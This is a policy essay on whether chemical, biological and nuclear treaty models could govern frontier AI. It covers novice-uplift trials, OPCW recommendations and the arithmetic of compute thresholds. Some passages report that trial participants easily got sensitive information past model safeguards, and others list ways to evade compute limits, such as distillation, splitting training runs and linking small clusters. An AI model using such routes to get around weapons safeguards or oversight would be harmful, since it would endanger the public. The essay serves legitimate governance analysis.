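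The best-known early evidence on uplift is a drug-discovery experiment that a small American company reported in 2022 and the OPCW's advisers later cited. The model proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, repeated that figure and also reported that many scientists consider existing safeguards sufficient. The researchers made none of the molecules and did not compare people who had the model with people who lacked it, so the experiment showed what software could propose but did not measure uplift in anyone's ability to make the molecules.

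Researchers later ran controlled trials with novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a working laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that stand in for the work of producing a virus. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI plus internet access, and gave the other 76 internet access alone. The models ran without safety filters that might have blocked some questions, and the staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used the models.

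Access to the models made no clear difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with access completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a gap well within what chance would produce (P = 0.759). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The detailed results are less reassuring. People with models did better than those without on four of the five tasks, and more of them succeeded at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In the task where they gained most, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without models, and they finished about six days sooner. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks together, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so there could be no effect, but a very large one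 is unlikely for those people and those models.

The trial could also have missed a real effect on the main result. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. But so few finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and they warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

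Trials on computers suggest the opposite. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without models, while the other 47, who had scientific training and programming experience, worked under only one condition. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, though the experts had no models and just 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

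*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that many novices in the laboratory trial failed before practical skill became the obstacle, in part because the models gave them bad advice. This helps explain the difference, alongside the more obvious possibility that practical work is harder than answering questions and that novices cannot learn it from text. The paper used the trial's conversations and notebooks to re-examine a step that people could solve entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 participants in the model group as getting it right, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had gone on to use a combination that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 completed the task, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41%.

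Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they reasonably expect that new trials could find greater uplift. Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would be more useful than any further study of the 2025 transcripts.

Developers have reached cautious conclusions from their own tests. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials in 2025 found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to the decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Anthropic called the decision a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's danger threshold. OpenAI took a similar step with its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, again without definite proof that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. Company trials of this kind had been very small,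 with about eight to ten participants. Even the larger academic studies measure performance on tasks, not attacks. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews the field with this gap as its main subject.

On this evidence, the models of mid-2025 helped novices a lot with desk work and modestly with laboratory work, and newer models probably help more with both. That is enough to make the risk legally foreseeable, so a government could no longer credibly claim after an attack that nobody had warned it. The parties have not agreed on any guidance about what Article IV would have required that government to do about AI.

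### What the treaty bodies have done

The OPCW has done the most detailed work. Its working group on AI had 15 members from 14 states parties and worked throughout 2025, with meetings in The Hague and Shanghai. The group's March 2026 report makes 16 recommendations, most of which concern the organisation's own use or knowledge of AI. For example, the report recommends that the OPCW hire data scientists, train inspectors in simulated chemical plants, and build a system that reads states' declarations but leaves the final check to a person.

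A few of the group's recommendations concern assistance. The group wants the OPCW to keep an up-to-date list of firms whose AI tools plan how to make chemicals, with special attention to tools that anyone can use without an identity check. OPCW staff would then tell these firms about the risks and encourage them to manage their products responsibly. The group also proposes a list of warning signs to help national authorities recognise misuse, such as unusual patterns of questions put to these tools. It suggests that the OPCW itself use AI to look for new routes to known chemical weapons, especially routes that avoid the chemicals on the convention's schedules.

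These measures are sensible, but they depend on persuasion. None of the 16 recommendations would oblige a firm to check its customers, and none addresses when a firm's help becomes assistance under Article I. Doing either was outside the group's role. *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation by Hotchkiss and Mousannif, the advisory board's secretary and the group's vice-chair, describes the group's assessment as purely scientific and technical and leaves political questions to the Director-General and the states parties. Those states could agree on an interpretation of "assist" without amending the convention.

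The BWC's parties have been slower. A working group has spent four years on ways to strengthen the convention and must report to a review conference in 2027. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reported that after the August 2026 session, the group had five negotiating days left to finish a report covering seven areas. Delegations had made progress on a body to review developments in science and technology, which would be the natural place to discuss AI, but they remained divided over transfer controls. Some states wanted easier access to biological materials, technology and expertise for peaceful purposes, and others wanted to keep their right to refuse transfers. The same dispute would make it hard to agree on stricter rules for AI models, because the models are useful to medical researchers in every country.

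On 7 December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the working group that AI and other advances were making it easier to get the means to develop biological weapons. He also said that the convention still had no permanent body to assess new science (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

The United States has proposed using AI as part of the remedy. In September 2025 President Donald Trump promised the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The promise marked a change of tone, 24 years after talks on a verification protocol collapsed. Smith and colleagues found in March 2026 that the idea had not moved beyond exploratory discussion. They doubt that software could reliably tell peaceful research from forbidden work,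 and they point out that the convention has no institution to weigh or challenge its findings.

The NPT's parties have done the least. Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) reports that the 2026 review conference failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons. The omission matters little for private groups, since the NPT's assistance clause does not cover them and enriched uranium and plutonium remain very hard to obtain. It matters more for states, because the United States and China have the leading AI companies and Article I binds both governments. The conference could have confirmed that giving a non-nuclear-weapon state a model to help design a bomb would be assistance, just as sending it an engineer would be.

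## Can rules for dual-use materials work for a general-purpose technology?

Governments wanted to abolish nerve gas without giving up pesticides, and to stop the spread of nuclear bombs without closing power stations, so the treaties needed rules for dual-use items. Under the BWC and CWC, whether an item is allowed depends on its purpose. The CWC also lists chemicals and sets quantity limits, and the NPT permits peaceful nuclear use under inspection.

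Frontier models have many more uses than chemicals or uranium, and governments have not agreed whether "dual use" is the right term for them. A 2023 US executive order applied the term to general-purpose models, but the EU's AI Act did not. *Double-edged tech*, a policy brief from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, found in 2024 that no widely accepted multilateral control list explicitly named advanced AI.

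Suppose a company runs a frontier model on its own servers. A drug maker uses it to design antidotes to nerve agents, and a student uses it to study chemistry. A foreign military laboratory, posing as another drug maker, uses it to find an easier way to produce a nerve agent. All three ask how nerve agents block an enzyme that the nervous system needs. Each of the treaties' rules would treat this model differently.

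### The purpose test

*What is a chemical weapon?*, an article on the disarmament research blog The Trench, explains that the CWC's definition of a chemical weapon starts from prohibition. Anyone who holds a toxic chemical needs a permitted reason to have it.

People can lie about their reasons, so the definition also requires the type and quantity of the chemical to fit the stated purpose. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls this the principle of consistency. A laboratory that tests gas masks can justify a few grams of sarin but not ten tonnes, and inspectors can measure how much it has.

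Chlorine is the closest precedent for a general-purpose technology. According to The Trench, the world produces and uses more than 55 million tonnes of it a year, far too much for any inspection system, so the CWC's schedules leave it out. Under the treaty's purpose test, it still becomes a chemical weapon when someone intends to use it as one. The Trench notes that Russia tends to emphasise the schedules over this test, which affects its position on chlorine. OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people. The purpose test makes such an attack illegal, but nobody could have used it to find the cylinders beforehand among all the world's chlorine.

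Under a purpose test for AI, the military laboratory would fail, and the drug maker and the student would pass. The model itself would also pass, even while one of its users was planning a weapon with it, because its developer built it to sell to the public. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023) points out that civilian developers do not design their products with military uses in mind.

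The quantity requirement would not carry over to AI. A chemical arsenal takes tonnes of agent, but a weapons laboratory needs only one copy of a model, and the same copy can serve millions of students. Counting each user's questions would not help, since a curious student may ask more than a weapons chemist. Without a quantity to check, the test depends on intent alone. Biology already has a version of this problem, because a laboratory can grow a large stock of a pathogen from a tiny sample.

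The requirement about type is more promising. A model trained specifically to predict which mutations help a virus spread between people has few peaceful uses, and a government could fairly ask its owner to justify it. It could ask the same about a copy of a general model with its safeguards removed, although researchers also use such copies to measure risk.

Companies can help apply a purpose test by checking their customers. In December 2026 the OPCW launched "Know Your Customer" guidelines to help chemical firms spot suspicious buyers (Indian Chemical News, *OPCW launches KYC guidelines to prevent diversion of chemicals for illicit use*, 2026). The OPCW working group on AI had already discussed similar checks for software that plans how to make chemicals. Suppliers could confirm a user's identity and, where appropriate, their employer and purpose before giving access to advanced features.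 They could also block attempts to design prohibited chemicals.

A chemical supplier sees an order for a drum of solvent, while an AI company can read its customers' questions, which often reveal what they are trying to do. The company loses this advantage if it publishes the model's weights. Even if it keeps the weights private, a military laboratory with a convincing false identity might get past its checks.

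### Lists with quantity limits

The CWC's schedules list chemicals and the annual quantities that trigger a duty to report or allow an inspection. Factory managers can plan production around these quantities, which they could not do if the rules depended only on other people's intentions. Guidance from the British authority that applies the convention (UKNA, 2025) gives the quantities for Schedule 2, and UKNA's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) gives those for Schedule 3.

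| Chemical | A site must report above | The OPCW may inspect above |
|---|---|---|
| BZ, an incapacitating agent (Schedule 2) | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Other toxic chemicals in Schedule 2 | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Precursors in Schedule 2 | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 chemicals | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The rules for Schedule 1 chemicals are much stricter. A state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.

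The drafters made the list hard to evade by naming families of chemicals as well as single ones. Under the convention's Annex on Chemicals, an entry for molecules with interchangeable groups of atoms covers every possible combination of those groups, except any that the schedules expressly exempt. A chemist cannot escape such an entry by swapping one of those groups for another. According to the OPCW's *Handbook on Chemicals*, governments declared 2,236 scheduled chemicals between 1997 and the end of 2023.

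The parties can also extend the list, though slowly. Attackers used a Novichok nerve agent on the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in March 2018. The purpose test already covered agents of this kind, but the parties did not vote to add them to Schedule 1 until November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020.

Even so, most of the factories open to inspection do not handle listed chemicals. According to BIS, the US Commerce Department bureau that applies the convention to industry, about 600 American sites are declared and open to inspection, and about 75 of them work with listed chemicals. Nearly all the others make ordinary organic chemicals in bulk. Inspectors are interested in them because a plant that makes pesticides might be able to switch to nerve agents. The CWC therefore covers production capacity as well as named substances, which is a useful precedent for AI.

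A list of AI models would go out of date much faster than the schedules. Sarin has had the same structure since German chemists discovered it in 1938. A regulator could list the company's model by name, but the list would not cover an update the developer released the next month, a version a customer had trained further, or a smaller model a rival had built from its outputs, a technique called distillation.

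Listing families of models would not solve this. Listing families of chemicals works because molecules with similar structures often have similar effects, and the guidelines for Schedule 1 rely on that. But two AI models with the same internal design can have very different abilities, depending on their training. Negotiators could instead list dangerous capabilities or amounts of training compute, but they would have to agree on how to measure them and where to set the limits.

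Another weakness of export-control lists is that a company could take its model outside the controls by publishing the weights. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the EU's rules and the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries coordinate their export controls, cover software made specifically for weapons but exclude software "generally available to the public".

Modern Diplomacy's *Rethinking Chemical Weapons Governance in the Age of AI* argues that the whole CWC assumes controlling toxins, precursors and factories is enough, while AI moves the risk into algorithms and data. That is a fair criticism of the schedules but not of the purpose test, which would cover the military laboratory's nerve agent however its chemists designed it. The chemists would still need ingredients and equipment, so the schedules would remain useful unless the model produced a route that used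 no listed chemicals.

### Permitted use under inspection

Unlike the CWC, the NPT starts from permission rather than prohibition. A state may even enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel if the IAEA can account for the material, so inspectors do not have to judge the state's intentions. If enough plutonium is missing, the state has to answer for it regardless.

This works because making a bomb changes something physical. A state has to take material out of peaceful use, enrich uranium far beyond what a power station needs, or build a secret plant to hide the work from inspectors. But the military laboratory does not take the AI model away from anyone, and the student may be using the same copy at the same moment.

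The IAEA also never has to find out what people do with the electricity from a reactor, because the danger lies in the fuel. Much of the danger from a frontier model lies in its output, so an inspector who wanted to separate peaceful from hostile uses would have to read users' conversations, including those of drug companies with valuable secrets. Even then, the inspector might not be able to tell a peaceful question about how a nerve agent works from a hostile one.

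Supervision would be easier where a design becomes a physical product. Cloud laboratories run experiments that customers order over the internet. The OPCW working group cites research in which RAND, an American policy institute, identified 15 organisations offering this service. The group warns that monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment may give only a partial picture when customers never handle either, and it suggests checking users and keeping records of the work they order. Fifteen organisations are few enough to supervise closely. However, a military laboratory has its own equipment and would not need these services, so this approach would work better against private groups than against states.

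### Why inspection suits some technologies

In 2023, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe proposed a general theory of why states manage to control some dual-use technologies and not others. They rate each technology on two scales.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Cheap technologies with many uses tend to be the most integrated.

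Low distinguishability makes cheating hard to detect, so states need close inspection. High integration makes inspection risky, because inspectors will also see military and commercial secrets unrelated to the treaty. States can often manage one of these problems. They accept inspectors in nuclear plants partly because a reactor reveals little about their tanks or aircraft. The naval powers that limited battleships in 1922 needed no inspectors, because their intelligence services could tell a battleship from a freighter. When a technology has both problems, states need more inspection than they can tolerate. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

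They tested the theory on 24 weapon technologies. Agreements failed for almost all the technologies in the dead zone, including cyber weapons, drones and, after 1970, space technology. They treat the BWC as the one exception, but a flawed one because of its verification problems.

| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How widely do people use it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
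| Nuclear | With difficulty | Narrowly, in both armed forces and industry | The NPT, with inspections |
| Chemical | With difficulty | Narrowly in armed forces, very widely in industry | The CWC, with inspections that protect trade secrets |
| Biological (since 1953) | With difficulty | Widely | The BWC, without inspections |
| AI (their forecast) | With great difficulty | Very widely in both | No agreement on military AI |

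A technology's position on these scales can change. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree to freeze ballistic missiles, largely because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space flights. By the early 1970s missiles were kept in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch centres. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

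A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. Three rounds of talks on a ban failed between 1978 and 1989.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone, and they call the obstacles to controlling it insurmountable. Any sign of a military purpose would be hidden in the software, and governments would refuse inspections of systems that their armed forces and companies use for many other things.

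That conclusion goes further than Vaynman and Volpe's evidence supports. They deliberately left out technologies that only improve other weapons, so their 24 cases do not include AI, and only five fall in the dead zone. Chemistry and biology also fit the theory poorly. By their own account, armed forces confine both kinds of weapon to specialised units and both civilian industries are widespread, yet only the CWC has inspectors. Quantity may explain part of the difference, since a chemical arsenal requires tonnes of material and a biological one can start from a vial. If so, AI seems closer to biology than to chemistry.

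The theory is also about distinguishing military from civilian use, which an AI treaty might not need to do. If a treaty limited the models that anyone could train, for any purpose, inspectors would not have to distinguish an army's models from a company's. The NPT works this way when it denies non-nuclear-weapon states even peaceful nuclear explosives. Such a rule would not protect secrets from inspectors, and everyone would lose the peaceful benefits of the forbidden models. Those benefits would probably be far larger than the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosives, such as their use in digging canals.

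### The generality objection

AI Frontiers argued in June 2025 that AI is too general for a nuclear-style regime. Nuclear technology's most important use in world politics is the bomb, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, so a regime designed around weapons restricts relatively little else. AI has uses in every industry. According to the article, the most common will probably be commercial, or military uses other than weapons, such as software that helps officers make decisions. A regime designed around a few dangerous uses would focus on the wrong things and neglect AI's economic benefits.

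The article adds that many advanced models are at least partly open, so anyone can download, copy and change them. It describes the fear that models could teach unskilled people to build weapons of mass destruction as serious, but the evidence as uncertain. It also says that having more people with physics doctorates would make such weapons easier to build, yet physics degrees are not regulated as weapons. Institutions already govern nearly every field in which people use AI, from bank loans to weapons testing, and the article favors improving them over spending years on an "IAEA for AI". The examples it recommends following include the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Telecommunication Union.

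Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that nuclear technology has "hard lines" between peaceful and military use. A country can run a power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel. No comparable line separates a peaceful AI system from a harmful one, because a system that helps chemists make a new drug could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

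The objection is strong against a rule that treats all AI like plutonium, but weaker against a rule for frontier models alone, which would leave most AI products untouched. The comparison with physics degrees is also flawed. A university needs years to train one physicist, who can refuse to help a terrorist and whom the police can arrest, whereas a company can start thousands of copies of a model within minutes. Chlorine is about as general-purpose as a chemical can be, but governments still banned its use as a weapon.

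### Negotiators had to draw the nuclear lines

Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?* that nuclear technology did not come with clear lines. Röhrlich writes that most proliferation crises centered on disagreements over where the line was. Governments settled where it lay through political, legal and technical bargaining, and adopted the instruments they could agree on, even when more reliable ones existed. In the early nuclear age, several people involved doubted that anyone could stop the bomb from spreading, and the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to create.

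The record supports Röhrlich over Klyman and Piliero, who say that bomb-grade enrichment and plutonium extraction have no peaceful purpose. France extracts plutonium from spent fuel to make new fuel for its power stations, and research reactors have used highly enriched uranium to produce medical isotopes. The standard safeguards agreement even allows a state to withdraw material from inspection to fuel a submarine.

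Iran has long argued that Article IV of the NPT gives it a right to enrich uranium, and the United States has long disagreed. In 2015 they and five other powers agreed that Iran would enrich to no more than 3.67% for 15 years. That level suits power-station fuel, but the NPT does not specify it, so negotiators had to choose it. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants.

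So the lack of an obvious line does not by itself rule out an AI treaty. But Röhrlich's argument does not show that negotiators could find a workable line. In the Iranian dispute, both sides could measure enrichment, and they disagreed about how much to allow. Negotiators on AI would also have to agree on which scale to use.

### Banning some uses and regulating others

A treaty can combine a few outright bans with lighter rules for everything else. Laura Bruun, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, calls these two-tier agreements and counts the BWC and CWC among them. She writes about autonomous weapons, which states have discussed for more than ten years without agreeing on a definition. She finds that past bans did not always depend on a clearly defined class of weapon. Some cover a physical type, such as cluster munitions. Others cover a function, such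 as mines that a person's presence sets off; an effect, such as permanent blindness; or a use, such as dropping incendiary bombs on places where civilians are concentrated.

For frontier AI, the upper tier could ban training a model specifically to design pathogens or nerve agents, as well as using any model to design them. The lower tier could require developers of other powerful models to test them for dangerous abilities before release and to check who uses the riskiest features. The student would hardly notice these rules, and the drug maker would have to prove its identity. The military laboratory would break a clear rule, as it already does under the CWC.

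This answers much of the generality objection, because the treaty would not need to classify AI itself as peaceful or hostile, but it would not make the military laboratory easier to find. Bruun also warns that strategic interests have shaped such agreements more than anything else. In the UN convention on particularly inhumane conventional weapons, the outright bans mostly cover weapons that armies did not want, such as lasers designed to blind people. Governments want frontier AI, so they would probably agree to ban only uses they had already given up.

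Klyman and Piliero would also prioritise limits on behaviour over limits on technology. They cite the 2015 pledge by Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to steal intellectual property by hacking, which let both countries keep their hackers and tools. Vaynman and Volpe suggest the same approach for technologies in the dead zone, but acknowledge that states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done. Governments can tolerate that delay when the damage is a stolen blueprint, but if someone used a model to engineer a contagious virus, the first sign of the violation might be an epidemic.

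## Where would an AI treaty draw its line?

To act before the damage is done, inspectors need a line that a violator crosses while it is still building something. Nuclear inspectors use the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb. *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy* (Kamel, 2024) gives this as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

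The IAEA plans its measurements to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which for plutonium is 8 kg. It aims to detect that loss within about a month if the material is ready for use in a weapon. A state that diverts a smaller amount, such as 7 kg, still breaks its safeguards agreement.

The IAEA's threshold of 8 kg of plutonium is measurable because inspectors can weigh and sample the material. It is also tied to the danger, since the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg and a manufacturer would lose some material. The threshold changes slowly because the physics of a chain reaction stays the same, and the IAEA has used it since the 1970s. Critics say 8 kg is too high because a skilled designer could build a bomb with half as much or less, but decades of weapons engineering have not made the figure meaningless.

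No candidate AI threshold has all these qualities. Kamel wrote that a significant quantity of compute would "always be a moving target", because better algorithms change how much compute is enough.

### Training compute

Lawmakers have mostly drawn the line by training compute, which a developer can estimate before training starts. The usual estimate is six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter (one of the learned numbers in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

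The strictest proposal, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, sets limits far below those in existing laws. It was written by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligent AI.

| Training compute | Source | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | MIRI draft | The state must report the training run in advance |
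| 10^23 FLOP | MIRI draft, for further training of an existing model | Ban |
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI draft | Ban |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | The law presumes "systemic risk", and the developer must test the model and report serious incidents |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 | The developer must report serious safety incidents and, if it is large, publish a safety plan |

DeepSeek-V3 would be illegal under the MIRI draft but falls below both the European and Californian thresholds. Those laws place duties on the most advanced developers, while the draft is meant to stop anyone from getting near dangerous capabilities.

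Because their aims differ, the lines go out of date in opposite directions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. A law meant only for the frontier would have to keep raising its line, or it would cover more developers behind the frontier every year. A treaty meant to block a particular level of danger would have to keep lowering its line, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute.

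Compute is also only loosely tied to danger. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on a range of tests, including doctoral-level science questions. MIRI's drafters say they would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they chose compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before it is trained.

### The arithmetic of the MIRI draft

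Besides limiting training, the draft requires international monitoring of any group of connected chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. The H100 is an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The threshold is meant to make forbidden training runs impractically slow on unmonitored chips.

One H100 performs at most 990 trillion operations a second on the 16-bit numbers that the draft uses as its standard. Sixteen of them therefore perform 1.584 × 10^16 FLOP per second. The time they need for each limit is the limit divided by that speed:

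- 10^22 FLOP takes about 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.
- 10^23 FLOP takes 73 days.
- 10^24 FLOP takes about 63 million seconds, or 731 days.

A violator running the largest unmonitored cluster at full speed would need two years to reach the banned amount of training compute. Chips rarely run at full speed during training, and at 40% of peak the violator would need five years. Using 8-bit numbers would roughly double the speed, cutting the five years to about two and a half.

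This safety margin shrinks as training methods improve. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as much compute to reach the same capability. After two years, matching today's 10^24 FLOP model would take a ninth as much compute, or 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The 16 chips could do that in 81 days instead of 731. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, the training time after *t* years is 731/*g*^*t* days.

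To restore the two-year margin, the negotiators would have to cut the hardware limit by the same factor of nine, from 16 H100s to fewer than two. The treaty would then start to cover small companies and university departments. With a tenfold yearly gain, the limit would fall to 0.16 of an H100 after two years, roughly one high-end gaming graphics card. Governments cannot inspect every gaming computer, and Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, that compute limits would probably stop working at this point.

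### How fast training gets cheaper

The threefold figure is close to the result of a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7 times a year. The plausible range was 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to gains of about 6.3 to 1.8 times a year.

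Newer estimates are further apart. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) put the gain at only 2.1 times a year over the same period. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by a researcher on the 2024 study, gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI's technical governance team, has the highest central estimate of these.

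| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to match today's 10^24 FLOP model on 16 H100s, two years from now | Years until that capability takes only 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*) | 166 days | 6.2 |
| 3 times (close to the 2024 study) | 81 days | 4.2 |
| 10 times (Epoch AI) | 7 days | 2.0 |
| 60 times (*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*) | 5 hours | 1.1 |

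The last column matters because the MIRI draft requires no report below 10^22 FLOP. Once a capability the draft was meant to ban takes less compute than that, anyone can legally train a model that has it unless the agency has already lowered the threshold.

The estimates differ partly because the data are poor. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes one common method. Researchers group models of similar capability, pick out those that used less compute than any earlier model in the group, and fit a line through them, which can be done with as few as three models. Epoch AI notes that such lines have occasionally implied implausible 30,000-fold gains per year. Companies also seldom publish how much compute they used, especially for training after the main run.

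The cause of the efficiency gain also matters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88% of it (measured on a logarithmic scale) to improvements that help more as training runs grow. For example, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this is right, a ban on large runs would itself slow the gain, because developers could not get the part that depends on scale. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated to 10^23. Epoch AI thinks better training data explains much of the gain, and a cap on compute would not stop people from improving data.

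How fast others catch up matters more for a treaty than how fast leaders advance, because a violator could copy methods that leading companies had already worked out. This makes the higher estimates harder to dismiss. But a sixtyfold annual gain would compound to 3,600-fold over two years, and no one has shown that it could last that long.

Progress may also have sped up since most of these estimates were made. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's published figures on how well its models predict text and found that the error has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The figures reflect both larger training runs and better methods, so they do not give a rate for efficiency alone, but they are a reason to treat threefold as a cautious assumption. The MIRI draft would restrict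 research on better training methods to slow the gain, and Barnett thinks any pause longer than a few months would need some such restriction.

### Compute that the thresholds miss

A developer can also reach a dangerous capability without a large training run of its own, for example by distilling a stronger model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. If the same ratio held for a 10^24 FLOP model, the copy would take 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 22 days on the 16 chips. The MIRI draft would require the developer to report that training run, but the run would be well below the threshold for a ban.

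Whether the teacher model's compute counts toward the student's total depends on the definition. The recitals of the EU's AI Act count compute spent generating synthetic training data. The MIRI draft defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's parameters, which excludes generating outputs for another model to learn from. Even the European rule helps little when a developer uses outputs from someone else's model, because the developer did not train that model.

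Models can also gain capability through post-training, which is further training after the main run. The MIRI draft sets a separate limit for it because between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download the weights of some of these models, so the limit is meant to stop large modifications rather than use. But developers could get around a limit on each run by splitting the work. Five runs of 5 × 10^22 FLOP would each stay under the ban but together use more than double the permitted amount. California's law avoids this by adding a developer's later training to the compute of the original run.

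None of these thresholds counts the compute used to run a finished model. Reasoning models work through a problem before answering, and they tend to do better when they can work for longer. A developer could therefore train a model just below the threshold and make up some of the difference by using more compute when running it. Barnett says governments might then have to monitor use as well as training. That would be much harder, since a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run. The problem would be more manageable if dangerous results took so much extra compute that only large, already monitored data centres could supply it.

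People might also combine small clusters. If developers learned to train efficiently over slow connections, ten clusters of 16 H100s could in principle finish in 73 days a run that would take one cluster two years. The MIRI draft forbids networking chips to get around the limit, but the limit alone would not prevent this.

### Tested capability

A capability threshold is tied to danger more directly than a compute threshold. It would apply to any model that could, for example, help a novice make a pathogen or break into a power grid, however much compute its developer used. Distillation and post-training would not change the threshold, because the test applies to the finished model.

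It would be hard to measure whether a model had crossed a treaty's line. Suppose a treaty banned any model that doubled a novice's chance of success at laboratory tasks. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial could not have shown whether the models it tested crossed that line, because the plausible range for their effect included both no effect and more than a doubling. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the AI evaluation organisation METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

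A test on a finished model may also come too late. Barnett points out that a state could delete a dangerous model and still be unable to prove to its rivals that no copy remained. Developers can test unfinished versions during training, and the MIRI draft would let its agency pause a run that showed worrying abilities. It makes sense to use compute to choose which runs to examine and tests to decide what happens next, but this works only while the runs that need examining exceed the compute line.

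### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that developers should instead compare models by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text it has not seen. It is reported as log-perplexity, the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, so a lower score is better. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means the model gave the right token a typical probability of 37%, and a score of 0.7 means 50%.

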